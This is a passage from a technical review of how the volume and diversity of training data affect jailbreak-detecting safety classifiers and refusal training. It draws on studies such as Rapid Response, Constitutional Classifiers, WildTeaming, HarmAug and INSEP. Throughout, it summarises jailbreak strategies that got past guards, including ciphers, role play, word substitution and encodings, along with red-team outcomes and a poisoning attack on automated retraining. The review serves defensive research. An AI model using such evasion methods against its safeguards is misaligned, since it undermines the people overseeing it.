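Some of the variants are closer to the training data than they appear in the table, because the guard was trained on all six strategies at once. The unseen variant of PAIR adds translated words, misspellings and random characters, all of which the ReNeLLM attacks in the training data already used. The unseen variant of Crescendo adds encoding, which the Cipher attacks in the training data also used, although with different codes. The original many-shot attack never got past the guard, so the researchers added a fixed sentence, addressed to the guard, to each message. If the variant with more examples also contains that sentence, as seems likely,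 the guard could detect both versions by it.

The benchmark also includes only one or two variants of each strategy, and other variants could have given a different result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 settings of one encoding attack on three models and found that success depended heavily on the setting. It attacked models rather than guards, but a guard that blocks one variant of a strategy may well miss a similar one.

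Finally, the tests use prepared sets of attacks, while a real attacker could keep trying against the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks around it. The 15-fold reduction was measured on variations chosen without reference to the guard, so it would probably be smaller against people searching for the guard's mistakes.

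### Rapid response in practice

Developers can generate variants of a jailbreak only if they know about it. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise harmful outputs afterwards, for example with a check that is too slow or expensive to run before the user sees the answer. Their experiment treated the judge model's verdict as the truth, so no successful attack went unnoticed. A real developer will miss some attacks, and the strategies it misses will produce no training data.

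Even quick detection comes after a jailbreak has first succeeded. Peng and colleagues think the approach may be inadequate where one harmful answer can do great damage. It suits misuse that requires many exchanges, and cases where people test a jailbreak on minor requests before serious ones, because the developer then has time to respond.

Anthropic, where some of the *Rapid Response* researchers worked, adopted the idea for the stricter safeguards it introduced in May 2025. It said it could quickly fix jailbreaks by generating synthetic ones similar to those it had found and training a new classifier on them. To find new jailbreaks, Anthropic pays rewards for reports of ones that work on many kinds of request, and hires outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets.

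The results for Sangfor's system are more detailed, though they come from the company and its academic partners. From April to June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, usually within 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff work. The manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues describe three jailbreak techniques in detail, and for these they also tested the guard on attacks from other researchers' papers. Training on harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese raised F1 from 72.7 to 96.7 on prompts from customer traffic and from 74.8 to 94.0 on a published attack of the same type. This supports Peng and colleagues' finding that the benefit extends to attacks related to the observed one. F1 on requests disguised as mathematics stayed at about 57 after the same training.

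The system handled every threat except an attack in a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues attribute this failure to the generating models, which write such languages poorly. Generator quality may therefore determine the outcome for a few strategies, even if it matters little for most.

Other developers now generate attacks without waiting for an observed jailbreak. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a guard with an attack generator that keeps evolving, and continuously trains the guard on the generator's output. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe texts across nine benchmarks, more than any guard it was compared with, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmless texts it blocked.

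Automatic retraining adds a risk, because attackers write the examples that the generator imitates. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker can corrupt the generated data this way, and that corrupting 1% of the training set can be enough to make the classifier block chosen kinds of harmless text or pass jailbreaks it was trained to stop. Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each new threat before the system generates anything, partly to make such poisoning harder.

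## More data and more transformations in Constitutional Classifiers

Peng and colleagues needed to see a jailbreak before they could generate others like it. Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2025, start from a written description of what to block, so the developer can make training data before anyone has attacked the system. Sharma and colleagues measured how detection changed as they increased the amount of training data and, in a separate experiment, the number of transformations.

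### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the main automated tests, the harmful content covered acquiring, making and delivering certain chemical weapons. The harmless content included school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. It also included crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier only had to catch requests about chemical weapons.

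A language model without safety training writes questions for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues then apply transformations, including translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), rewriting in the style of known jailbreaks, and combinations of these. They also add ordinary harmless queries and answers.

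The texts that go into this process are not seeds, because a question that a model writes from a rule can be blunt enough for any guard to block. A transformation can therefore either vary the surface of a text or add an attack strategy to it, and a count of transformations includes both kinds. For the invented classifier that must block cooking questions, paraphrasing "How do I bake bread?" is surface variation, while putting the same question into a play about a ship's cook adds an attack strategy.

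For the prototype that people attacked, the researchers also used automated red teaming. They gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it outline a long conversation, then fill in each stage. Many of the resulting attacks got answers that looked harmful but didn't address the original question, and training on these attacks made the classifiers worse. The researchers then kept an attack only if its answer overlapped enough with the answer a model without safety training gave to the plain question. This checks the labels using the answers instead of the prompts, which is useful because heavily disguised prompts are hard to judge directly.

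They balanced these attacks with about as many harmless questions on dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two groups usually made up less than 2% of the training examples. Sharma and colleagues report that automated red teaming improved the prototype, but they left it out of the classifiers for the main automated tests because, in preliminary experiments, the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels noisier.

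### Three scaling curves

The scaling experiments measured the share of harmful texts that a classifier caught while false positives stayed within fixed limits. Each chart has one curve for all the test attacks and another for attacks made with methods not used in training.

| What the researchers varied | Input classifier | Output classifier | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the classifier | Five sizes | Five sizes | Detection rose consistently |
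| Share of the training data | 1/64 to all of it | 1/64 to all of it | Detection improved substantially |
| Number of transformations | 1 to 66 | 0 to 11 | Detection generally rose |

The vertical axes run from 30% to 100%, but the paper doesn't list values for the plotted points. It is therefore better evidence for the direction of each trend than for how large an effect ten times more data has.

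The data curve covers a 64-fold range, or nearly two tenfold increases. The difficulty is that a smaller subset of the data can contain fewer original questions as well as fewer versions of each. Suppose that every question has ten versions and the researchers kept texts at random:

| Share of texts kept | Questions with at least one version left |
|---|---|
| 1/64 | 15% |
| 1/16 | 48% |
| 1/4 | 94% |
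| All | 100% |

Under these assumptions, going from 1/64 to 1/4 of the data mostly adds new questions, while going from 1/4 to all of it adds almost only new versions of questions already present. The last part of the curve is therefore the relevant one for judging whether more versions help. But even a precise reading of it would be hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't give the number of versions per question or explain how the researchers drew the subsets. The smaller subsets presumably also contained less harmless text, which affects detection at a fixed false positive rate.

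Sharma and colleagues ran the transformation experiment with a quarter of the relative training tokens, and apparently used the same amount at every point on the curve. If so, the classifier with 66 transformations was trained on no more text than the classifier with one, and the improvement came from variety. This is reasonably good evidence that a developer with a fixed amount of training text should spread it over many kinds of transformation.

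This result is weaker evidence about surface variation. The paper doesn't say which transformations it added first, so the gain could come mainly from jailbreak styles, with paraphrase and translation contributing little. Some transformations also appeared in both the training data and the test attacks, so adding more of them made the training data more similar to the test. The curve for unfamiliar methods avoids only the second problem. The benefit may also be smaller with the full training set, since in image experiments by Geiping and colleagues, the most varied alterations helped most when there were few real images.

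Neither curve isolates the effect of ten paraphrases per seed question. To measure that, the researchers would have had to keep the seed questions fixed and compare the results of using one version of each, ten paraphrases of each, and ten exact copies of each.

Larger classifiers also detected more with the same amount of training data, and larger input classifiers lost less of their accuracy on unfamiliar methods. This fits Redwood Research's suspicion that its own classifier was too small to learn much from its adversarial examples. A developer whose classifier stops improving with more variants might therefore do better with a larger model.

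All of these measurements come from Anthropic, which trained the classifiers, built the test attacks and used its own models to grade the answers. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of the method for security reasons, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the experiments.

### Attacks made with unfamiliar methods

For the tests, the researchers took ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with attack methods from published papers, internal red teaming, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation, often combining several methods in one attack. They discarded prompts that drew no harmful answer from a model without safety training, which removed many attacks that had lost their meaning.

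*Constitutional Classifiers* set aside 5,681 of these attempts, which used methods absent from the training transformations. Some used entirely new jailbreaks, and others came from efforts to beat classifiers specifically. This set is a harder test of generalisation than the one in *Rapid Response*, where each unseen variant was closely related to a strategy in the training data.

The guarded system blocked 95% of attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers refused 14%. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement reports the same result as a drop in attack success from 86% to 4.4%, about a 20-fold reduction.

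It is not entirely clear which attempts these figures cover. The paper describes them as held-out jailbreaks, while the announcement refers to 10,000 generated prompts, which is more than the 5,681 made with unfamiliar methods. If the figures cover the larger set, many of the blocked attacks may have used transformations from the classifiers' training data. The 95% figure would then be good evidence that the system works against a broad mixture of attacks, but it wouldn't show how well it handles new methods alone.

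The results are also less precise than 5,681 independent attempts would give, because every attempt uses one of the same ten questions. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval around an attack success rate of 4.4% would extend about half a percentage point each way. With about 568 attempts per question, even a low correlation of *r* = 0.05 between attempts on the same question would reduce the effective sample size to 194 and widen the interval to about three points each way. This imprecision is far too small to explain the fall from 86%, but a small difference between two classifiers on this test could easily be due to the choice of questions.

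The input classifier did worse on the unfamiliar methods than on the full set of attacks, as expected, but the output classifier did better. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the methods were new only to the input classifier. A new way to disguise a question can still lead to an ordinary answer, and the output classifier had trained on many such answers. The second is that the unfamiliar attacks more often damaged the guarded model's answers, and garbled answers look suspicious.

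Later tests by Cunningham and colleagues make the second explanation plausible. They tried two attacks that scatter the request through a longer text and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of questions right on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. An attacker who found a milder disguise would get better answers, and an output classifier might also be less likely to flag them. The output classifier's good result on unfamiliar methods may therefore not extend to the most useful attacks.

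### What the harmless examples contribute

The largest training-data effect that the paper quantifies came from examples that contain no attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the data generated from the harmless list, keeping the pool of ordinary harmless text in both cases. Including the generated data improved robustness by more than 40%, though the paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

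Adding harmless examples to the training data can help a classifier detect more attacks. A classifier that has seen few harmless questions about chemistry will give many of them high scores. To keep false positives within the limit, the developer has to raise the threshold, and attacks that score below it get through. Once the classifier learns to score the harmless questions lower, the developer can lower the threshold and catch those attacks.

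The researchers also split the harmless list into three groups: harmless chemistry, harmless questions on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. Removing any one group made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single group was the most important for both classifiers. In preliminary work, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding which harmless subjects a classifier blocked too often, adding these to the list and retraining.

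A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain less from only rewording attacks than from also adding harmless texts close to the boundary. Rewriting both harmful and harmless examples, as section two recommended, does not by itself add new harmless subjects.

The limits on false positives also apply only to the kinds of text on which the researchers measured them. The classifiers hardly increased refusals on Anthropic's chatbot traffic, but they blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% in an easier set. They also blocked 3.4% of WildChat conversations about chemistry, in addition to those the guarded model itself refused. If extra training data had made the classifiers stricter mainly about advanced chemistry, a limit based on general conversation would hardly have detected it. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the chemistry questions at the same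 level of robustness.

### People who looked for gaps

The 5,681 attempts were fixed in advance, but people can change an attack after it fails. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of the prompts that red teamers had sent to the prototype:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
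| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers worked far better than safety training on these prompts. But the prototype blocked far too much ordinary traffic for commercial use, so its results show what the method can achieve when false positives hardly matter. The improved classifiers did even better on the same prompts and blocked about 1.74% of traffic. However, the red teamers had not attacked those classifiers and might have found different weaknesses in them.

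Some of the most successful red teamers made harmful questions look innocuous, and others asked for very long answers. The automatic grader counted how many expected topics an answer covered, so a long answer could score well by including general information. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the red teamers mostly exploited the grader instead of getting round the classifiers. As evidence, they note that the successful attacks included no well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject while leaving the harmful intent explicit.

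More paraphrases of blunt harmful questions would do little to help the classifier judge the innocuous versions, which were closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless or already across it. The developer first has to decide where that boundary lies and then write examples on both sides of it.

A public demonstration in February 2025 gave people another chance to jailbreak the system. According to Anthropic, the 339 participants who got the model to answer at least one of eight questions together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Then four participants did, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role play, and replacing harmful words with innocent ones.

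These attacks were of known types. The researchers had trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up coded communication, and the training data included text in the style of known jailbreaks, but evidently some versions of these strategies still got through. An automatic grader gave the participants quick feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, an advantage real attackers would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them on the attacks it saw.

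### The classifiers in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used the same method to generate training data for the successor system, but much of their improvement came from other changes. They used their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier, with no special training for the new task, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by more than half. The old output classifier was a smaller model, so some of the improvement may come from having a larger model check the answers.

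They then reduced the compute the system needs by splitting it into two stages. The first classifier screens every exchange, and a second, which uses more compute, examines only those that look suspicious. In the final version, the first stage is a probe of the guarded model's internal activity. The system averages the scores of the probe and the second classifier to determine whether to block a suspicious exchange.

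| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

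The fall in compute is beyond doubt, but the differences in robustness are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, red teamers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models, half of the target questions and the rewards also changed between tests. Specialists working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Nobody had found one for the final system when Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarised the results.

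The paper's one direct finding about the quantity of data conflicts with the earlier curve. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about 25% of the available exchanges because using more did not improve it. The remaining exchanges may have been too similar to the first quarter to add anything. Alternatively, the probe, which only computes a weighted sum of features of the model's activity, may have been too simple to learn more from data that would have continued to improve a fine-tuned language model. This second explanation is at least as likely, because the earlier classifiers were fine-tuned language models.

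They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had not used for training. Splitting the data by person matters for the same reason as splitting it by seed, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

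Combining the probe with a small external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers of different sizes. All had trained on the same kind of data, but the probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's, so each could catch attacks that the other missed. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test attacks, which slightly inflates the results, although equal weights worked almost as well for the combination with the probe. A developer who gains little from more variants may still get more out of the existing data by training a second, different type of classifier on it.

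Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving training data with automated red teaming, examples closer to real traffic, and synthetic examples that show exactly where the boundary lies. None of these suggestions is to produce more rewordings of the same texts. They also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommend regular red teaming by people.

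The final system was tested on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, in a trial that recorded which exchanges it would have blocked. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. By July 2026, according to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic was using the same two-stage design against cyber misuse of Claude Opus 5, with a probe on all traffic and a trained classifier for suspicious conversations. Those safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs. A classifier would need examples of both kinds of file to learn this distinction, no matter how many reworded versions of each example it saw.

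## Volume and diversity compared directly

Anthropic's scaling curve for training data can't separate the effect of volume from that of diversity. A cleaner experiment would change one and hold the other fixed, as Anthropic's test of the number of transformations apparently did. Most other experiments with similar designs used a different task or trained a chat model to refuse, and their definitions of diversity differ.

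### Four measures of diversity

The simplest measure of diversity counts distinct word sequences, usually of two or three words. Self-BLEU measures repetition using BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 1 that rises as a text shares more one- to four-word sequences with a reference text. It compares each text with the others in its set and averages the results, so a low value means varied wording. Embedding distance measures how far apart the texts' embeddings are and is meant to capture differences in meaning. A person or a language model can also count the attack strategies, which requires deciding when two strategies are the same.

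These measures can disagree. Here are four texts for the invented classifier that must block cooking questions:

1. Play a baker and tell me how to make bread.
2. Pretend you work in a bakery, then explain your recipe for loaves.
3. Teach me to bake bread as a cook in a play.
4. Teach me to bake bread as a comment in a program.

| Measure | Texts 1 and 2 | Texts 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
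| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0.63 |
| Attack strategies | 1 | 2 |

Texts 1 and 2 differ more in wording than texts 3 and 4 do, but both are role play. Texts 3 and 4 share most of their words, but text 4 hides the request in a programming task. An embedding model would probably place all four close together, because each asks how to make bread. A developer who selected training data by Self-BLEU would choose texts 1 and 2, and the classifier would be trained without an example of a request disguised as programming.

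Real attacks show the same disagreement. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) compared several automatic ways of writing jailbreaks. One was PAIR, which Peng and colleagues also used. Another, AutoDAN, starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and evolves them. The study's own method, WildTeaming, has a language model combine tactics from real conversations. The results against Vicuna, an open chat model, were:

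| Method | Requests with a successful attack | Average similarity of successful attacks | Tactics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 89% | 0.97 | 36 |
| PAIR | 94% | 0.53 | 27 |
| WildTeaming | 93% | 0.53 | 55 |

AutoDAN's attacks had nearly identical embeddings, yet they contained more tactics than PAIR's. This is probably because a long human-written template can combine many tactics, and every attack made from it repeats them. The embeddings of PAIR's and WildTeaming's attacks were equally varied, although WildTeaming used twice as many tactics.

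The attack success rate doesn't measure diversity either. The study gave each method 30 attempts per request and averaged its success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five different attacks. A method that always finds exactly one would score 20%. AutoDAN scored 19.4%, PAIR 59.5% and WildTeaming 88.1%. A developer who collected AutoDAN's successful attacks as training data would therefore get roughly one distinct attack per request, however long the program ran.

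### Twenty rounds of human attacks

Redwood Research concluded that it should have retrained its classifier much more often while contractors were attacking it. A year before Redwood's paper, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams et al., 2021) tested frequent retraining on a model that reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement follows from it. This is not a safety task, but people were also trying to fool the classifier, and the researchers collected equal amounts of other data for comparison.

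Three groups of paid workers each wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds, all about the same ten paragraphs. The first group wrote without a model. The second saw a fixed model's prediction for each statement and earned a bonus for fooling the model. The third did the same with a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers then checked the labels, and the researchers discarded statements on which the checkers disagreed too much.

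| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements written | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Statements kept | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement (BLEU × 100) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Labels a model could guess without the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

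The researchers compared the groups' diversity on samples of equal size. For the main test, they and some colleagues wrote about 1,000 new statements on the same paragraphs, without a model to fool. After all 20 rounds, the classifier trained on attacks against the retrained model got 84.4% of these right. It made 26% fewer errors than the classifier trained on statements written without a model, which implies that the latter got about 79% right. People got 93.2% right.

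Volume cannot explain this result, since the better classifier had 10% fewer statements to learn from. Diversity may not explain it either. Statements aimed at the retrained model were 20% longer than those written without a model, which could alone explain a 10% increase in distinct word pairs. Statements aimed at the fixed model were slightly more alike than those written without a model, yet they too produced a significantly better classifier. Both sets of targeted statements contained fewer shortcuts, meaning that a model shown only the statement was less able to guess the label. This could explain much of the improvement without any gain in diversity.

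The ranking also depended on the amount of data. For the first four rounds, statements written without a model gave the best results. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples may be hard to learn from. Adversarial statements also cost about twice as much each, so a developer with a small budget would have done better to buy ordinary ones. For safety classifiers, this matters most when a developer starts on a new category of harm and has few ordinary examples of it. Redwood, by contrast, already had a large set of ordinary snippets.

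When the researchers trained a newer model on the same data, the advantage of the retrained-model data over the no-model data shrank to 16% fewer errors. Twenty rounds of attacks improved the classifier on the ten paragraphs, but on two other datasets for the same task, none of the three sets of statements made it noticeably better than it had been at the start.

### More varied paraphrases

The workers in that experiment could write whatever they liked, so their statements differed in length, difficulty and topic as well as wording. Cegin and colleagues kept more fixed. They compared a plain request for paraphrases with the three methods described in section two: taboo words, hints and chaining. For every method, they started from six seeds per class and asked for five paraphrases at a time. Across five language models, six datasets and repeated rounds of collection, they gathered 142,500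 paraphrases. They then trained two classifiers, BERT and the larger language model Mistral, on the results.

The table compares each method with the plain request across the 30 combinations of language model and dataset. The last two columns count only statistically significant differences in accuracy.

| Method | More distinct words | Mistral more accurate | Mistral less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
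| Taboo words | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Hints | 9 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Chaining | 10 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Taboo words were the only reliable way to get more varied wording, but hints improved the classifier more often. For BERT, which showed few significant differences overall, taboo words lowered accuracy in three combinations and raised it in one. Cegin and colleagues conclude that diversity of wording does not correlate with classifier performance.

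That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Thirty tests at the usual 5% level would produce only one or two significant differences by chance, so nine improvements for Mistral suggest that taboo words did help it. The taboo words increased the number of distinct words by only about 2 to 10%, and this increase was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that a small increase in word variety helps little, but it did not test a large increase.

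Hints evidently improved something that a count of distinct words doesn't measure. When the researchers replaced the unusual paraphrases in the prompt with random ones, average accuracy fell in 29 of 30 combinations for BERT and 27 of 30 for Mistral, although few of these differences were significant on their own. The unusual paraphrases may have led the language model to vary sentence structure, or shown it what a good paraphrase looks like. Using hints and taboo words together did not add their benefits, and for BERT it significantly lowered accuracy in five combinations.

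Mistral's accuracy was 1 to 11% higher with hints than with the plain request, and BERT's was 0.6 to 2.5% higher. The training sets were small (roughly 200 to 700 texts) and contained news, reviews and spoken commands. The experiment is therefore a limited guide to adversarial examples, as are the earlier studies of ordinary text.

### New harmful prompts against reworded ones

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) compared new and reworded prompts as extra training data for a safety classifier. They wanted a guard small enough to run on a phone, so they trained DeBERTa V3, the model Redwood had used, to imitate the much larger Llama Guard 3. They started with data from WildGuardMix and tried adding prompts reworded by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words, as well as new prompts from two kinds of generator. In their main method, a small Gemma model wrote 100,000 new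 harmful prompts, other models answered them, and Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels.

The first five columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking score, and the last gives F1.

| Added to the training data | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Average | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.787 | 0.684 | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.727 |
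| Word edits of existing prompts | 0.839 | 0.714 | 0.879 | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.713 |
| New prompts from a generator rewarded for harmfulness | 0.779 | 0.719 | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.805 | 0.728 |
| New prompts from Gemma | 0.879 | 0.755 | 0.884 | 0.827 | 0.836 | 0.736 |

Gemma's prompts gave the best results on average, and the crude word edits improved ranking half as much. The edits also lowered F1, probably because they shifted the guard's scores relative to its threshold, as happened with the guard that Ilin and colleagues retrained.

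The advantage of new prompts over reworded ones also depended on which model wrote them. Lee and colleagues tried five other language models in place of Gemma, though the number of prompts may have varied. The average ranking score with these models was between 0.812 and 0.822, compared with 0.816 for word edits, so new prompts from most generators did about as well on ranking as edits of old ones. New prompts from all five models had higher F1 scores, from 0.730 to 0.739, compared with 0.713 for word edits.

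Almost all of the gain in ranking came from OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. These tests contain prompts without answers, and the new training data included a copy of every prompt with no answer attached, to prepare the guard for such tests. So some of the gain may come from the format rather than from new kinds of request. On the WildGuardMix test, which comes from the same source as the original training data, the guard did slightly worse with Gemma's prompts than without them.

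Lee and colleagues also varied the number of Gemma's prompts from 20,000 to 100,000. The guard kept improving, but by less and less, which they attribute to possible redundancy among the prompts. Clustering the training data by program gave 65 groups of prompts without Gemma's prompts and 332 with them. But the second dataset also had 100,000 more prompts, and a larger collection tends to form more groups anyway.

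A further experiment suggests that a missing strategy can matter a great deal. The guard trained with Gemma's prompts did badly on requests encoded as numbers, with a ranking score below 0.5. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 25 encoded requests and answers, mixed with ordinary training data, and the score rose above 0.9. Against this attack, 25 examples of the right strategy helped more than 100,000 prompts in plain language. But with so few examples, the test texts must have closely resembled the training texts, if they were not the same ones, so the result doesn't show that the guard could handle other codes.

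### Chat models that learn to refuse

The largest experiments trained chat models to refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from detecting them. A chat model has to produce a suitable answer, and it has no threshold to adjust to trade missed attacks for false alarms. The experiments' results are still relevant because the training prompts are similar.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* first searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for jailbreak tactics. GPT-4 listed the tactics in 16,854 harmful prompts, and a program grouped tactics with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters. A sample of 500 prompts from an existing safety dataset contained only 66 clusters. Sample size explains part of the difference, but the prompts from real conversations also used more tactics each, an average of 6.3 compared with 1.8. Many of the clusters are stylistic tricks, such as putting a content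 warning before the request, so the number of attack strategies, as this report defines them, must be far lower. Still, searching real conversations can turn up strategies that a developer hasn't thought of.

The study then used these tactics to create WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts and responses. It contains plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind. Chat models were trained on different amounts of this data, mixed with a standard set of general instructions. More data gradually made the models safer against both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. According to the study, this improvement continued with far more safety data than earlier research had used, and did not harm the models' general abilities.

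When the researchers varied the composition instead, training on either plain requests or jailbreaks improved safety against the other, but training on both gave the best protection. All four parts of the data helped balance refusing harmful prompts with answering harmless ones. This is evidence for including different types of example, but only weak evidence for rewording them, because each jailbreak in WildJailbreak uses its own selection of tactics, so a larger sample adds more combinations of tactics.

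Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested rewording more directly in *INSEP*. They wanted to protect chat models from attackers who edit a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse. This attack depends on a measurable difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, so the researchers trained models to reduce that difference while still refusing harmful prompts.

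They started with 1,627 harmful prompts and added paraphrases and translations into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back. One model checked that each rewrite kept the meaning, and a guard checked that it was still harmful. This gave 5,056 prompts, including about two accepted rewrites for each original. They also tried a separate set of 50,050 plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The harmless prompts were the same in every row below. The two numbers in each cell come from two ways of choosing prompts for each training step.

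| Harmful prompts | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,627 originals | 0.806 / 0.784 | 0.894 / 0.900 | 0.698 / 0.694 |
| 5,056 with rewrites | 0.813 / 0.783 | 0.899 / 0.882 | 0.700 / 0.689 |
| 50,050 from WildJailbreak | 0.821 / 0.796 | 0.772 / 0.788 | 0.668 / 0.665 |

Safety is 1 minus the average harm under attack, and helpfulness is 1 minus the fraction of harmless prompts the model refused. The combined score also includes a general knowledge test.

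Tripling the number of prompts by rewording them made almost no difference. It raised the combined score by 0.002 with one selection method and lowered it by 0.005 with the other. Brugere and colleagues still used the extended set in their final method. They write that a search over training settings favoured it, but the table they cite lists other settings and not the choice of prompts.

The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. By the formula for effective sample size, families of about three texts at *r* = 0.8 are worth only 16% more than the originals alone. The formula also fits this case better than most, because the attack and the defence both rely on averages over prompts. The researchers trained a single model with a billion parameters, three times for each condition. Rewording could therefore be useless or slightly useful, but the result is not compatible with a large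 benefit for this model.

The WildJailbreak row is a less clean comparison because its prompts came from a different source. Thirty-one times as many prompts made the model slightly safer, and on safety alone this set ranked best of the three. But the model also refused many more harmless prompts, so its combined score was lower.

### Where volume won, and what changes along with diversity

More volume helped in several of these experiments. The chat models in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* became safer as the amount of data grew, and the small guard improved up to 100,000 new prompts. Sangfor's guard also benefited from volume in a sense, since it did much worse when Ming and colleagues kept only the difficult examples. But in all these cases the extra examples were new prompts or new combinations of tactics, not rewordings of a fixed set of seeds, so adding volume also added diversity.

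This is the main objection to most comparisons in this area, and it applies in both directions. In WildTeaming's source data, for example, the larger of the two collections provided 8,981 prompts with 3,903 clusters of tactics. Adding the other collection's 7,873 prompts increased the number of prompts by 88% and the number of clusters by 46%, to 5,688. A developer who only wanted more data would therefore have ended up with more varied data too. Conversely, an experiment that adds a new type of example usually also makes the dataset larger, unless the researchers remove other examples, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

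The effect of better labels can also be mistaken for the effect of diversity. Each of Gemma's prompts gave the small guard new verdicts from Llama Guard 3, the model it was trained to imitate. A reworded prompt probably gets the same verdict as the original, so it adds less information even if its wording is completely new. The label checks in *INSEP* made the reworded prompts more reliable but removed many of them, probably including some of the most unusual.

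Wallace and colleagues come closest to avoiding both problems, because all their groups wrote the same number of statements and went through the same label check. The more varied data produced better results, even though fewer of its statements remained after the check. But the groups' statements also differed in length and in the shortcuts a classifier could learn from them, and the classifier was not a safety classifier. None of the studies in the table compares ten paraphrases of each adversarial example with the same number of new adversarial examples.

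| Study and model trained | Factor varied | Factor fixed | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues: text classifier | Who or what people wrote against | Statements written, paragraphs, label check | About 1,000 expert statements | Attacks on a retrained model gave 26% fewer errors than plain data, but plain data was best for the first four rounds |
| Cegin and colleagues: text classifiers | Method of prompting for paraphrases | Seeds per class, paraphrases requested | Test sets of six ordinary datasets | The method with the most varied wording was not the one that helped most |
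| Lee and colleagues: small guard | New prompts or word edits | Guard model, original training data | Four public safety tests | Gemma's new prompts did best, but most other generators ranked texts about as well as word edits |
| Lee and colleagues: small guard | 20,000 to 100,000 new prompts | Generator, guard model | The same four tests | Steady improvement with diminishing returns |
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale*: chat models | Amount of safety data | Source of the safety data | Plain requests, jailbreaks, general tasks | Gradual improvement in safety |
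| *WILDTEAMING at Scale*: chat models | Types of example included | Source of the safety data | Plain requests, jailbreaks, general tasks | Plain requests and jailbreaks together gave the best protection |
| Brugere and colleagues: chat model | 1,627 prompts, or 5,056 with rewrites | Original prompts, harmless prompts | Harmful requests under attack, harmless prompts, general knowledge | Almost no difference |

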